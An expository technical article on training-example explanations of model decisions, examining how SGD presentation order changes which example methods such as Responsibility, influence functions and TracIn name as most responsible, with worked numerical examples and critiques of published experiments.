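# Order dependence in explanations that name the most responsible training example

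## How training works and what it means to explain a decision by a training example

To train a machine-learning model, engineers collect a large set of examples, such as photographs with labels, and run a program that adjusts the model until its outputs fit them. A training-instance explanation explains one of the model's outputs by naming one or more of those examples. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog". The explanation might be a training photograph of a long-haired dog on a similar sofa, or a picture of a cat that somebody had wrongly labelled "dog". Some methods name only the most responsible example, meaning the one they score highest for that decision. But most modern models learn from a few examples at a time, in random order, and a different order can change which example scores highest.

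One reason people want these explanations is to understand how a model reaches its answers. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) compared two classifiers that told dogs from fish, using a test photograph of a fish that both got right. For the neural network, the most helpful training images shared the distinctive look of a clownfish, and some helpful images even showed dogs. The support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, had relied on training images whose raw pixels were similar to those of the test photograph.

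Another purpose is to find bad data. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after deleting most of the young children from its 20,000 training records. Four children remained, three of whom had returned, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Scoring the training records for a child the model had misclassified exposed the cause, because the four children scored 30 to 40 times higher than the next record.

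These explanations also matter for assigning credit. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) mentions copyright disputes and fair payment in data markets, where someone's pay may depend on the score.

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) reports that the top-scoring training examples are often outliers or mislabelled items, and that the same few come up for many unrelated decisions. The five highest-scoring training examples for each of 10,000 test images given to an image classifier included only 4,869 different examples. Such examples are useful to an engineer looking for errors in the data, but much less useful to someone who wants to know why the classifier labelled a particular cat as a dog.

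### Stochastic gradient descent

A neural network computes its output from the input and many adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function compares each output with the right answer and gives a number that is lower for better outputs. Training searches for weights that make the loss low across the training examples. It is guided by the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly. Changing the weights by a small amount in the direction opposite the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

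Computing the gradient over the whole dataset before every small move would cost too much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead makes each move on a small group of examples, called a batch:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient on the current batch

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. In symbols, following the textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the update at step k is

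θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − (ηₖ / |Bₖ|) × Σ ∇L(z, θₖ)

Here θₖ stands for the weights before the step, ηₖ for the learning rate, Bₖ for the batch and |Bₖ| for the number of examples in it. The sum runs over the examples z in the batch, and ∇L(z, θₖ) is the gradient of the loss on example z. Some authors leave out the division by batch size, which only changes the scale of the learning rate.

An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. With 50,000 photographs and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps. The training program usually shuffles the examples before each epoch, so that the model is not trained on all the cats before all the dogs. The starting weights are normally random too. A training run is one execution of this procedure, with its own starting weights and sequence of batches. The presentation order is the order in which the run gives the examples to the model. Two runs on the same photographs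 will differ unless they use the same random seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices.

The gradient in the update depends on the current weights, θₖ. An example's effect on the model therefore depends on which examples came before it.

### Leave-one-out influence and the influence function

The most direct way to find out what an example contributed is to take it away. Leave-one-out influence is the change in a model's output or loss when one removes a single example from the dataset and retrains. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, define it through the loss:

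leave-one-out influence of z on q = L(q, θ without z) − L(q, θ)

In this formula, z is the training example, q is the case to explain, θ is the final weights after training on everything, and "θ without z" is the final weights after training on everything except z. A positive value means that the loss on q is higher when z is left out, so z was helping. The label on q doesn't have to be the true one. To explain why the model classified the cat as "dog", we can label the photograph "dog", and a high score then means that z pushed the model towards that answer.

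The trouble is the cost. Scoring every one of n training examples takes n + 1 training runs, which for 50,000 photographs means 50,001.

The influence function is a way to estimate the same quantity without retraining. It comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning. Instead of deleting z, one asks how the best-fitting weights would shift if z counted very slightly more or less in the average loss. Calculus gives the answer, and one then extends it in a straight line to the point where z does not count at all:

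estimated change in L(q) on removing z = (1/n) × ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ̂)

- n is the number of training examples. Each has a share of 1/n in the average loss, and removal takes that share to zero.
- θ̂ is the set of final weights, on the assumption that they minimise the average loss.
- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and ∇L(q, θ̂) is the gradient on the case to explain. The raised ᵀ turns the second list of numbers on its side so that the whole product comes out as one number.
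- H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It records how sharply the loss curves in each direction around θ̂. H⁻¹ is its inverse, which gives more importance to directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

The score is high when training on z and training on q would move the same weights in the same direction, when z would move them a lot, and when a shift in that direction would raise the loss on the rest of the data only slightly. Koh and Liang's own formula has a minus sign and no 1/n because it describes counting z more rather than removing it.

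A small case shows how accurate the estimate can be. Let the model be a single number θ, let each of the n training examples be a number y, and let the loss be ½(θ − y)². The best θ is then the mean of the examples, m. Removing y shifts the mean by exactly (m − y)/(n − 1), while the influence function gives (m − y)/n. With 100 examples, the estimate is 1% too small. Koh and Liang found a similarly close match between predicted changes in loss and those from actual retraining for logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits.

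### The assumption that order does not matter

Using the symbol θ̂ implicitly assumes that a dataset determines a single set of final weights. More generally, according to Wang and colleagues, the classical literature usually assumes that the learning algorithm is permutation-invariant, meaning that it gives the same result whatever the order of the training data.

This is true when the loss is strongly convex and training runs to convergence. A strongly convex loss is bowl-shaped, curving upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount, so it has exactly one lowest point, which converged training reaches. Shuffling the data does not move that point, because the average loss is a sum over the examples and does not depend on their order.

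Both conditions are needed. Consider the one-number model again, with two examples, 10 and 0, a starting value of 4 and a learning rate of 0.5. The gradient on an example y is θ − y. If SGD uses the 10 first, θ goes from 4 to 7 and then to 3.5. If it uses the 0 first, θ goes from 4 to 2 and then to 6. The loss is convex and has its minimum at 5 in both cases, but after one pass through the data, θ depends on the order. Many further passes, with a learning rate that shrinks slowly enough, would bring θ to 5 in either order.

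Neural networks meet neither condition. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) points out that a network with more weights than training examples has many equally good minima, and that which one it reaches depends heavily on details of the optimisation, including the starting weights. Engineers also commonly stop training before it converges, to save computation or keep the model from fitting the training data too closely.

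Bae and colleagues measured how this affects the influence function. They split the gap between its estimates and true leave-one-out retraining into five parts, and three of them accounted for most of it. The first arises because the estimate describes an adjustment from the final weights, while true retraining starts from scratch. The second comes from a damping term, which practitioners add so that H has an inverse and which keeps the estimate close to the existing weights. The third is the lack of convergence. None of these is a numerical mistake. On this account, the influence function estimates roughly how a trained network would shift if one removed the example while keeping the network's predictions close to what they were. That may well be worth knowing, but it describes a small change to one existing model and does not predict what a fresh run without the example would produce.

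Koh and Liang had reported a more encouraging correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for a small network that had not converged. In the plot of those results, however, Mucsányi and colleagues see two clusters that follow the overall trend, with little correlation inside either one. The test also could not show whether another run would have ranked the examples the same way. To measure the actual changes, Koh and Liang removed each example and continued training from the existing weights, so every comparison depended on the starting weights and presentation order of the original run.

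Their most persuasive applications are also the ones where the assumption is safest. The hospital model was a logistic regression, and so was a spam filter on which they used influence scores to find deliberately flipped labels. In the dog and fish network, they trained only the last layer, which, as they note, amounts to logistic regression on the features that the frozen layers compute. With a little regularisation (a penalty on large weights), a loss of this kind has a single minimum, so the order of the training examples doesn't affect the final model once training converges. These cases don't justify the same confidence in explanations of a network trained in full.

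Large language models are even further from the classical setting. Wang and colleagues (2024) describe them as often trained for just one epoch because their datasets are so big. The model is then trained on each example only once, and an example near the start of the run updates weights that are very different from those near the end. The influence function has no term for an example's position in the run, so two identical copies of a document get identical scores even if one came in the first batch and the other in the last. Presentation order still affects the scores because it helped to determine the final weights, θ̂.

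Actually retraining the model does not remove the problem either. If two runs on the same data already give different results for the cat, comparing one run with a photograph to one run without it mixes the photograph's effect with ordinary variation between runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the training must be repeated and the results averaged, and that the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

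### Three meanings of "most responsible"

When the dataset alone determines the final weights, "the effect of this example on the model" has a fairly clear meaning. Otherwise, it can mean at least three different things, and an example can rank first under one meaning and very low under the others.

Step-change scores identify the example that changed a model most when one training run used it, by crediting each example with the change in weights or loss at the steps that used it. Mucsányi and colleagues describe one such method, TracIn, which adds up the changes in the loss on q across those steps. With batches of one, the scores of all the examples sum exactly to the total change in that loss over training. *Responsibility* (Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial, 2022) proposes a method of the same name that uses changes in the weights instead. Step-change scores depend on the history of a particular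 run, so a different answer from another run is not necessarily a fault.

One way to explain a decision by a training example is to ask which example's removal would change the result. Leave-one-out influence measures that change, and the influence function is the usual way to estimate it. If training is random, one also has to specify what stays fixed when the example is removed. One can retrain with new starting weights and a new order, or keep the original run and drop the example from a single step. Wang and colleagues call the second option trajectory-specific leave-one-out.

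*Which example is valuable to any model trained on such data?* The answer should not depend on one particular run, so a score that changes with the shuffle cannot answer this question by itself. Expected influence averages an influence score over many runs with different starting weights and orders. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the case of an attacker who plants harmful examples in somebody else's dataset. The attacker cannot know the victim's random seed, so the examples have to work on average. A related measure, the Shapley value from game theory, averages an example's leave-one-out influence over all possible subsets of the rest of the data, with equal total weight for each subset size. The number of training runs needed to compute it exactly can grow exponentially with the size of the dataset.

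Suppose the training set for the cat classifier contains ten nearly identical photographs of one fluffy dog. In a given run, whichever comes first may change the weights a lot, and the other nine may add little because the model already fits them. The first photograph could then get a much higher step-change score than the others. But removing it and retraining would change almost nothing, because the other nine would have the same effect. If the scores were averaged over many shuffles, all ten photographs would get about the same score, probably a modest one.

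Published papers use the same wording for these different meanings. Koh and Liang use "most responsible" for the training points whose removal matters to a prediction. Khadivpour and colleagues use it for an example they identify from the weight changes in a particular training run, and they argue that earlier methods were instead meant to find something objective about the training data.

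## The measure that names one most responsible example

Responsibility is meant to answer an ordinary user's possible question about what a model learned that led it to a decision. Khadivpour and colleagues define the most responsible training example as the one that most altered the most activated weight, meaning the one with the largest output when the trained model processes the case to explain. The finished weights do not show which example changed them, so a program has to keep records throughout training. Explaining a decision then only takes a lookup in those records.

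### From weight changes to a named example

During training, the program compares every weight before and after each batch. For weight i, the size of the change is

Δwᵢ = |wᵢ after the batch − wᵢ before the batch|

The vertical bars mean that the direction of the change does not count. Each weight has its own list, with one entry for every training example, and all the entries start at zero. After each batch, the program adds Δwᵢ to the entry of every example in that batch. With Rᵢ[m] for the entry of example m in the list of weight i, the tally at the end of training is

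Rᵢ[m] = the sum of Δwᵢ over all batches that contained example m

The most responsible example for weight i is the one with the largest entry in its list.

To explain a decision, one feeds the case into the finished model and computes each weight's output. In the simplest reading, this is the weight multiplied by its input, then passed through the activation function, a fixed rule such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The program then finds the weight with the largest output and names the example at the top of that weight's list. The search can cover the whole network, one layer, or only the weights that belong to a particular class. Khadivpour and colleagues leave this choice to whoever applies the method, although it can change which example is named.

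Suppose a model has two weights and three training examples, A, B and C, and trains for two epochs with one example per batch. The weights start at 0.2 and 0.4 and change as follows.

| Example used | Change in weight 1 | Change in weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, first epoch | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| B, first epoch | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| C, first epoch | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| A, second epoch | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| B, second epoch | +0.2 | −0.1 |
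| C, second epoch | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The final weights are 0.6 and 0.4. For weight 1, the tallies are 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C, so A is the most responsible example. For weight 2, they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so B is the most responsible. If a new case has an input of 1 for weight 1 and 0.5 for weight 2, the outputs are 0.6 and 0.2. Weight 1 is the most activated, so the explanation is A. If the inputs are 0.2 and 1 instead, the outputs are 0.12 and 0.4, so weight 2 is the most activated and the explanation is B.

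The case only determines which list is used, so every case that activates weight 1 most strongly gets example A, no matter how different the cases are. The influence function and TracIn instead compute a separate score for each pair of training example and case.

A's tally for weight 1 also includes changes that mostly cancel out. A raised the weight by 0.5 and later lowered it by 0.4, a net change of 0.1, but its tally is 0.9. Khadivpour and colleagues describe the named example as the one that "most positively impacted" the weight, but a sum of absolute values cannot establish this because it counts increases and decreases alike.

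With larger batches, two examples that always shared a batch would have identical entries in every list, even if one had produced nearly the whole change. Khadivpour and colleagues acknowledge that they assume equal credit within a batch, and that this assumption may not suit every optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates). In the experiments that name an example for each decision, they mostly trained with batches of one, which avoids the problem but needs a separate update for every example. The lists can also become very long. LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, has 61,706 weights, so a full record for the 60,000 training images in the MNIST digit dataset would have about 3.7 billion entries.

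### The Super Mario version

*Explainability via Responsibility* (Khadivpour and Guzdial, 2020) describes an earlier version of the measure, built for an agent that designs Super Mario Bros. levels together with a person. The agent takes a partly finished level and adds ground, enemies and other pieces. It was trained on sessions in which people designed levels with other AI partners. As an explanation, the user sees the finished level from the most responsible session, which is meant to suggest where the agent's additions are heading.

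In this version, the program added up the changes with their signs and took absolute values only at the end of training, because positive and negative changes can counteract each other. For weight 1 in the table, the totals are +0.1 for A, +0.5 for B and −0.2 for C, so this rule names B, whereas the 2022 rule names A. Both rules name B for weight 2.

With batches of one, the signed sums add up exactly to the distance between the starting weight and the final one: 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6. The absolute sums measure how much each example moved the weight along the way, including movement that later updates undid. Khadivpour and colleagues say they changed the rule because they only wanted to find the most impactful examples. But they also say they want to reflect the information inside the final weights, and the signed sum seems better suited to that. They had tried separate tallies for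 positive and negative changes, and thought these promising for regression, where a model predicts a quantity.

The 2020 version also looks for the most activated filter rather than the most activated weight. A filter is a small block of weights that a convolutional network applies at every position of its input to detect a pattern. Each weight has its own top example, and the program names the example that is the top one for the most weights in the filter. The tests used only the first layer, which has eight filters of 544 weights each. Leaving ties aside, the program can therefore produce at most eight different explanations from that layer for all of a trained agent's decisions.

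The 2020 tests replayed sessions from earlier studies, so no users took part. Khadivpour and Guzdial cut the agent's next addition into three-by-three patches and counted how many also appeared in the named level. In 38 cases from the older AI partners, the average overlap was 0.465 for the named level and 0.384 for 20 random levels. In 46 cases from the agent itself, it was 0.288 against 0.247. They also looked at pieces that users had kept and later deleted, or deleted and later put back, and compared the named level with what had changed in between. The named level scored 0.172 against 0.165 for random levels in one set of sessions, and 0.267 against 0.233 in the other. These results suggest that the named levels are somewhat better than random ones. Random levels are a weak comparison, though, and picking a past level that looked like the current one might also have beaten them.

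### A second model as the judge

The 2022 paper added a comparison of that kind, a nearest-neighbour baseline. The baseline shows the training example closest to the case among those in the class the model predicted, with distance measured pixel by pixel for images. It uses the model's prediction but no information about how the model was trained.

Khadivpour and colleagues first tested the explanations on another model. They trained a classifier, which they call the actor, on 30,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection to sort them into ten classes. It was right on about 60% of the test set, which was useful because they needed many errors. They then trained a second network, the evaluator, to predict from a photograph whether the actor had classified it correctly. The evaluator's training set consisted of the photographs that the actor had got wrong in a separate batch of 20,000,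 plus an equal number that it had got right. In one condition the evaluator received only the photograph. In each of the others it also received a training image chosen by Responsibility, by influence functions or by nearest neighbour.

The evaluator's accuracy was 0.641 with Responsibility, 0.612 with influence functions, 0.582 with nearest neighbour and 0.586 with no explanation. The precision and recall figures in the paper imply that the actor was right in about half of the test cases, so guessing would have scored about 0.5. None of the evaluators was good at the task, but the Responsibility images did seem to add some information. They probably did more than reveal the actor's predicted class, which the evaluator without explanations never learned, because the nearest-neighbour images always came from that class and brought no improvement. However, the paper gives a single figure for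 each condition, with no spread over repeated training of the actor or the evaluator. Without that spread, the gap of three percentage points between Responsibility and influence functions is hard to interpret, especially for a method whose premise is that training runs differ.

In the second task, the actor classified 2,000 film reviews as positive or negative. The evaluator scored 0.747 with Responsibility, 0.626 with nearest neighbour and 0.686 with no explanation. The comparison left out influence functions because the original implementation did not handle text. The actor was right 73.3% of the time, so an evaluator that always answered "right" would have scored 0.733. Responsibility scored only slightly higher than that, although its lead over the alternatives looks larger than in the first task. The evaluator with Responsibility came close to always answering "right". It recognised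 97.4% of the actor's correct decisions, and its "right" answers were correct 76.2% of the time, only slightly more often than the constant answer would be. Its training set must also have been tiny, because each round had only 150 reviews to draw on. At the actor's error rate, about 40 of those would have been misclassified, giving a balanced set of roughly 80. The film-review result therefore adds little to the one from CIFAR-10.

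### Three hundred online workers

For the study with people, Khadivpour and colleagues trained VGG-16, a standard image classifier, to distinguish birds, cats, dogs, aircraft and cars. They recruited 300 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave each worker two of six kinds of explanation, chosen at random. Three kinds (LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM) highlight the parts of the test image that mattered most to the model's answer, and the other three (responsibility, influence functions and nearest neighbour) each show a training image.

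Each worker first saw five test images with the true class, the model's answer and both explanations. The worker then saw five more images with the explanations but without the model's answer, and had to guess which of the five classes the model had predicted. The model was right on half of each worker's ten images. Workers earned three dollars, plus 20 cents for each correct guess. At the end, they chose which of the two kinds of explanation they had seen was more understandable and which they preferred.

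| Explanation | Pair accuracy (%) | Accuracy of workers who preferred it (%) | Times chosen as more understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 64.8 ± 7.7 | 81.50 | 50 |
| Responsibility | 62.6 ± 3.7 | 83.64 | 59 |
| LIME | 56.2 ± 11.5 | 50.0 | 50 |
| SHAP | 55.4 ± 9.0 | 53.33 | 36 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.8 ± 8.9 | 47.47 | 59 |
| Influence functions | 50.2 ± 7.9 | 42.72 | 46 |

Pair accuracy is the average over all workers who saw a given kind of explanation, whichever other explanation was shown with it. Responsibility and nearest neighbour both did significantly better than influence functions, and no other differences were significant. A worker who ignored the explanations and named the animal or vehicle in the picture would have scored about 50%, because the model was right half the time.

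Workers did about as well with nearest neighbour as with Responsibility, so the study doesn't show that the record of the training run helped anyone predict the model's output. Both kinds of image may have helped simply by showing an object of the predicted class. That can't fully explain the results, because the authors say the influence-function images also revealed the class, and workers did worst with those. The authors suggest that workers found it harder to see how those images related to the test image. They also conclude that nearest neighbour told workers the class without helping them understand what the model had learned. That may be true, but the same could hold for Responsibility, since the task only asked for the class.

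The accuracy of workers who preferred a given kind of explanation is harder to interpret. Workers who noticed in the practice round that the training image showed the model's answer would have had good reason to prefer that kind of explanation, and would also have guessed well afterwards. The high figures for Responsibility and nearest neighbour could come from such workers.

Khadivpour and colleagues released the paper as a preprint, and its participant counts do not add up. Six kinds of explanation make 15 pairs, and 20 workers saw each pair. Each kind appears in five pairs, so 100 workers should have seen it, but the paper reports 75. The votes also fit 100, since the 300 votes average 50 per kind and each kind should win half its comparisons on average. With 100 workers, 59% of those who saw Responsibility found it the more understandable of their two explanations. With 75, the figure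 would be 79%.

Khadivpour and colleagues think the human results support using a second model as a judge, but nearest neighbour came last with the evaluator and first with people. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, argue that stand-in measures rarely reflect how useful an explanation is, and they tested whether 14 recent multimodal language models could replace human participants in five earlier studies. The models only had to rank the explanations in the same order as the human results did. A stand-in is certain to preserve that order if its error varies between explanations by less than the human results do. In a study about improving a classifier, where the human differences were small, only five of the 14 models agreed with the human order clearly enough to rule out chance. A one-layer network trained from scratch seems a much less likely substitute for a person.

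Neither of the 2022 tests included the most informative comparison for order dependence. One could train the same model again in another order, then give the evaluator or the workers the examples named in that second run as explanations of the first model. If they predicted the first model equally well with these examples, the help would not have come from that model's particular training history.

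### Three seeds, and the case for depending on the run

In an appendix, Khadivpour and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on MNIST three times with different random seeds. For each of the ten output neurons, one per digit, they picked four training images: the one that made the largest positive change, the one that made the largest negative change, the one that came up most often for positive changes, and the one that came up most often for negative changes. That gave 40 images per seed. Some images appeared under all three seeds, and each seed also had images of its own.

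The paper gives no overlap figure, so readers cannot tell whether the runs shared three images or thirty. A seed normally sets both the starting weights and the presentation order, and the experiment did not vary them separately. The experiment also used signed changes on the output neurons instead of the absolute tally, and it named images for neurons without explaining any decision. It shows that the top images can differ between runs, but not how often they differ or how much of the difference comes from order.

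The paper presents the differences as confirmation that Responsibility can capture how each model trained. Different names are weak evidence for this, because a program that picked images at random would also give a new set for every seed. The shared images are more informative, because random sets of 40 out of 60,000 would almost never have an image in common. Something about those images must have persisted from run to run. The images behind positive changes tended to have the right label but an unusual appearance, and those behind large negative changes had another label but closely resembled the digit in question. These are properties of the images and do not depend on when a run used them.

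In 2020, Khadivpour and Guzdial described it as a "quirk" of their approach that the most responsible instance depends on presentation order. They accepted that the measure therefore reveals no inherent quality of a training instance, only its relevance to one model with one training history. The 2022 paper presents the same property as a strength. According to the paper, the most responsible examples should differ each time a model is trained on the same data, because the method reflects how a particular model came about. The paper argues that training is partly random, so the examples that matter most on average may not be the ones that shaped a given model. A user who wants to know why this model called a cat a dog has no direct interest in other models that the same data could have produced.

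This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the method is unstable. But it only justifies dependence on the run in general, and does not show that this tally picks out the examples that shaped the model. A large total of weight changes can include many that cancelled out, as with example A, and the paper does not test what happens to a decision when the named example is missing from the run. The defence also limits how the result can be used, because it ties the result to one run. Yet the same appendix uses Responsibility to search for mislabelled training data, and a wrong label is a fact about the data that holds in every run.

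### Six pullovers and one image

Another appendix experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. A simple network misclassified 70 of 600 test images, including seven pullovers that it classified as coats. Six of those seven had the same most responsible training example. Five of seven shirts misclassified as T-shirts also shared a most responsible example, as did all three shirts misclassified as pullovers.

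Khadivpour and colleagues see this as a way to find out where a model fails, and perhaps to remove training images that confuse it. They could be right, since training on a coat that looks very much like a pullover might have shifted some of the network's weights in a direction that later caused all six errors.

The way the method works could also explain why these pullovers share a training image. Pullovers that the network takes for coats probably resemble each other, so they are likely to activate the same weight most strongly. If they do, they all receive the same training image, because each weight has only one example at the top of its list. That image would be the one that moved the weight most, and might have no special connection with pullovers. The paper does not report whether most of the coats that the network classified correctly also led to this image. If they did, the image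 could hardly explain the errors in particular.

We can also expect certain images to be at the top of many lists. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, gradient sizes can vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set, and large gradients most often occur because the model predicts an example wrongly or without confidence. With plain SGD and batches of one, each weight changes in proportion to its gradient. An image that the model keeps getting wrong therefore keeps adding large amounts to its entries, while one that the model learns early soon adds almost nothing.

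Influence functions also select the same few examples repeatedly, which Barshan and colleagues attributed to those examples' large effect on the whole model. Responsibility is not corrected for this effect, but when Barshan and colleagues divided each influence score by the size of the effect, the top-five lists for their test images contained more than five times as many different examples.

More recent evidence comes from *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), which studied small language models. For each case, the study selected ten training texts and measured how closely a weighted average of their gradients could reproduce the case's gradient. With two gradient-based methods of scoring influence, the ten most influential texts did far worse than ten random ones, at about −22 decibels against −2.6. Errors that large arise only when the selected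 texts' gradients are many times longer than the case's. The result therefore partly reflects the size of the gradients, and a low score does not prove that a text was irrelevant. But Responsibility ranks examples only by the size of the changes they made, so it is at least as exposed to this problem.

The image shared by the six pullovers may well be an unusual or difficult one that would rank high in many training runs. It may also have ranked first because of when this run used it. The experiment covered a single run, which is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

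## Why the order of the data changes which example is named

Timing alone can decide which training example ranks first, as the earlier one-number model shows. The model has a single weight w, and its loss on a training example x is ½(w − x)². At a learning rate of 0.5, each SGD step moves w halfway to x. The weight starts at 0, each batch holds one example, and the dataset is A = 10 and B = 8.

### Two examples that agree

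If the run uses A first, the weight goes from 0 to 5 and then to 6.5. If it uses B first, the weight goes from 0 to 4 and then to 7. There are several sensible ways to decide which example did more.

The step-change score is the distance the weight moved when the run used the example. The surviving share is the part of the final weight that comes from the example's value. Each step keeps half of the old weight and adds half of the new example, so after two steps the final weight is a quarter of the first value plus half of the second. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out, applied to the weight instead of the loss, skips an example's step, keeps the other step, and measures how far the final weight shifts.

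| Order | Path of the weight | Step change | Surviving share | Shift if skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 10, then B = 8 | 0, 5, 6.5 | A 5, B 1.5 | A 2.5, B 4 | A 2.5, B 1.5 |
| B = 8, then A = 10 | 0, 4, 7 | A 3, B 4 | A 5, B 2 | A 3, B 2 |

The step-change score names whichever example came first, and the surviving share names whichever came last. The skipping method names A in both orders, but with different scores.

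The first example takes a long step because the weight is still far from both values, which leaves little distance for the second. But the second step also halves whatever the first put into the weight, so the last example has the larger surviving share. Skipping accounts for both effects. In the first row, A's step of 5 counts for only 2.5 because the step on B would have halved it, while B's step of 1.5 counts in full. For two positive values and a constant learning rate of up to 0.5, this rule always names the larger value, whichever comes first. That is no longer guaranteed when the examples conflict or the learning rate changes, which weakens the case for preferring the rule.

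### Two examples that conflict

Now let B be −8, so that the examples pull the weight in opposite directions. Two nearly identical photographs of a cat, one labeled "cat" and the other "dog", would have a similar effect on a classifier.

| Order | Path of the weight | Step change | Surviving share | Shift if skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 10, then B = −8 | 0, 5, −1.5 | A 5, B 6.5 | A 2.5, B 4 | A 2.5, B 6.5 |
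| B = −8, then A = 10 | 0, −4, 3 | A 7, B 4 | A 5, B 2 | A 7, B 2 |

The table gives sizes without direction. All three rules name the last example in both orders. The later step is longer than the earlier one because it has to undo that step before it can get closer to its own value.

Step-change scores therefore favour the first example when the examples agree and the last when they conflict. Whether an example benefits from coming early or late depends on what the run used before it.

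Order changes the name only when the two examples are of similar strength. If B is 4, the step-change score names A in both orders (5 against 0.5, and 4 against 2), and the same is true if B is −4. When A is 10, a positive B smaller than A must be above about 6.7, or a negative B below −5, for order to change the name. However, a real training set probably contains many examples of similar strength, so a small change in score at the top of the ranking can change the name.

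### The same final model with a different name

Two runs can produce the same model and still give different explanations. Suppose A = 10 and B = 8, as before, and the learning rate is 1 for the first step and ½ for the second. With A first, the weight goes from 0 to 10 and then to 9, the mean of the two values. With B first, it goes from 0 to 8 and then also to 9.

The step-change score still names whichever example came first, by 10 to 1 in one run and 8 to 1 in the other. The surviving shares are now 5 for A and 4 for B in both orders. The rule based on skipping a step no longer names A both times, and instead names the first example in each order. When A comes first, skipping the step on A would take the weight from 0 to 4 instead of 9, a shift of 5, while skipping the step on B would leave it at 10, a shift of 1. When B comes first, skipping B shifts the weight by 4 and skipping A shifts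 it by 1.

Nobody could recover this difference from the final weight. The influence function uses only the final weights and the data, so it would give the same scores for both runs. Step change and skipping also depend on the training path, and they credit one use of an example at one point in a run. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes this as choosing an occurrence of the example, rather than the example itself, as the unit, and notes that such work gives up the requirement that attribution be permutation-invariant.

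### Why two updates do not commute

The same reasoning works for networks with many weights. Let θ be the weights before two SGD steps, g_A and g_B the gradients of the two examples' losses at θ, and H_A and H_B their Hessians, which record how the losses curve. After a step on A, the weights are θ − ηg_A. The run then computes B's gradient at these new weights, not at θ. For a small learning rate η, that gradient is approximately

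g_B − ηH_B g_A

The correction is B's curvature multiplied by the movement that A caused. Subtracting η times this gradient gives the result for A then B, and exchanging the letters gives the result for B then A:

θ_AB ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

θ_BA ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

The terms with a single η are the same in both lines, so they cancel when we subtract:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

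In the one-weight model with A = 10 and B = 8, the gradients at 0 are −10 and −8, and the curvature is 1 for both examples. The formula gives 0.25 × (−10 + 8) = −0.5, which exactly matches the actual difference, 6.5 − 7, because the loss is quadratic. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves that the formula's error is at most proportional to η³ when the curvature changes smoothly near the starting weights. On real networks, *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) reports that the measured gap was 0.99 to 1.00 times the predicted gap for learning rates up to 0.01.

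Mathematicians call the expression in brackets a Lie bracket. It is zero when each example moves the weights only in directions where the other's loss is flat, for instance when the two examples affect separate parts of a network. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the training example lie bracket*, describes computing it for pairs of individual examples on a real network and calls the amount of computation reasonable. For longer sequences, *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) shows that all orders agree in the terms with a single η and differ from η² onwards.

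The formula gets less reliable as the number of steps grows. Sweeney used it to predict which of two datasets a language model should train on first to reach a lower loss on a third. In 1,020 trials with a Llama model, the prediction was right 81.5% of the time after 20 steps on each dataset and 65.3% after 50. Guessing would be right half the time. A training run has many thousands of steps, so the formula explains why order matters but cannot predict the effect of shuffling all the data in a run.

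The bracket also describes only the gap between the two final models, and the change in credit can be much larger. In the one-weight model, A's step shrinks from 5 to 3 when A comes second, a reduction of η²H_A g_B = 2. B's step shrinks from 4 to 1.5 when B comes second, a reduction of 2.5. Swapping the order changes the final weight only by the difference between these reductions, 0.5. If both examples had the value 10, the final weight would be 7.5 in either order and the bracket would be zero, yet whichever example came first would get a credit of 5 and the other 2.5.

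A learning rate of 0.5 exaggerates how much one step affects the next. At 0.01, the second of two identical examples in a row would move the weight only 1% less than the first. But the effect builds up over a run. An example with the value 10 moves the weight by 0.1 if it comes at the start, and by about 0.037 if it comes after a hundred steps on other examples of the same value. Moving an example from the beginning of a long run to the end can therefore matter a lot, although swapping two neighbours matters very little.

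### TracIn with and without the sequence

Most step-change methods look at the loss on the case to explain, since a large movement of the weights may have nothing to do with that case. TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, credits an example with the reduction in that loss whenever the run uses the example. In its exact form, for batches of one,

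exact TracIn of z on q = the sum of L(q, θₖ) − L(q, θₖ₊₁) over all steps k that used z

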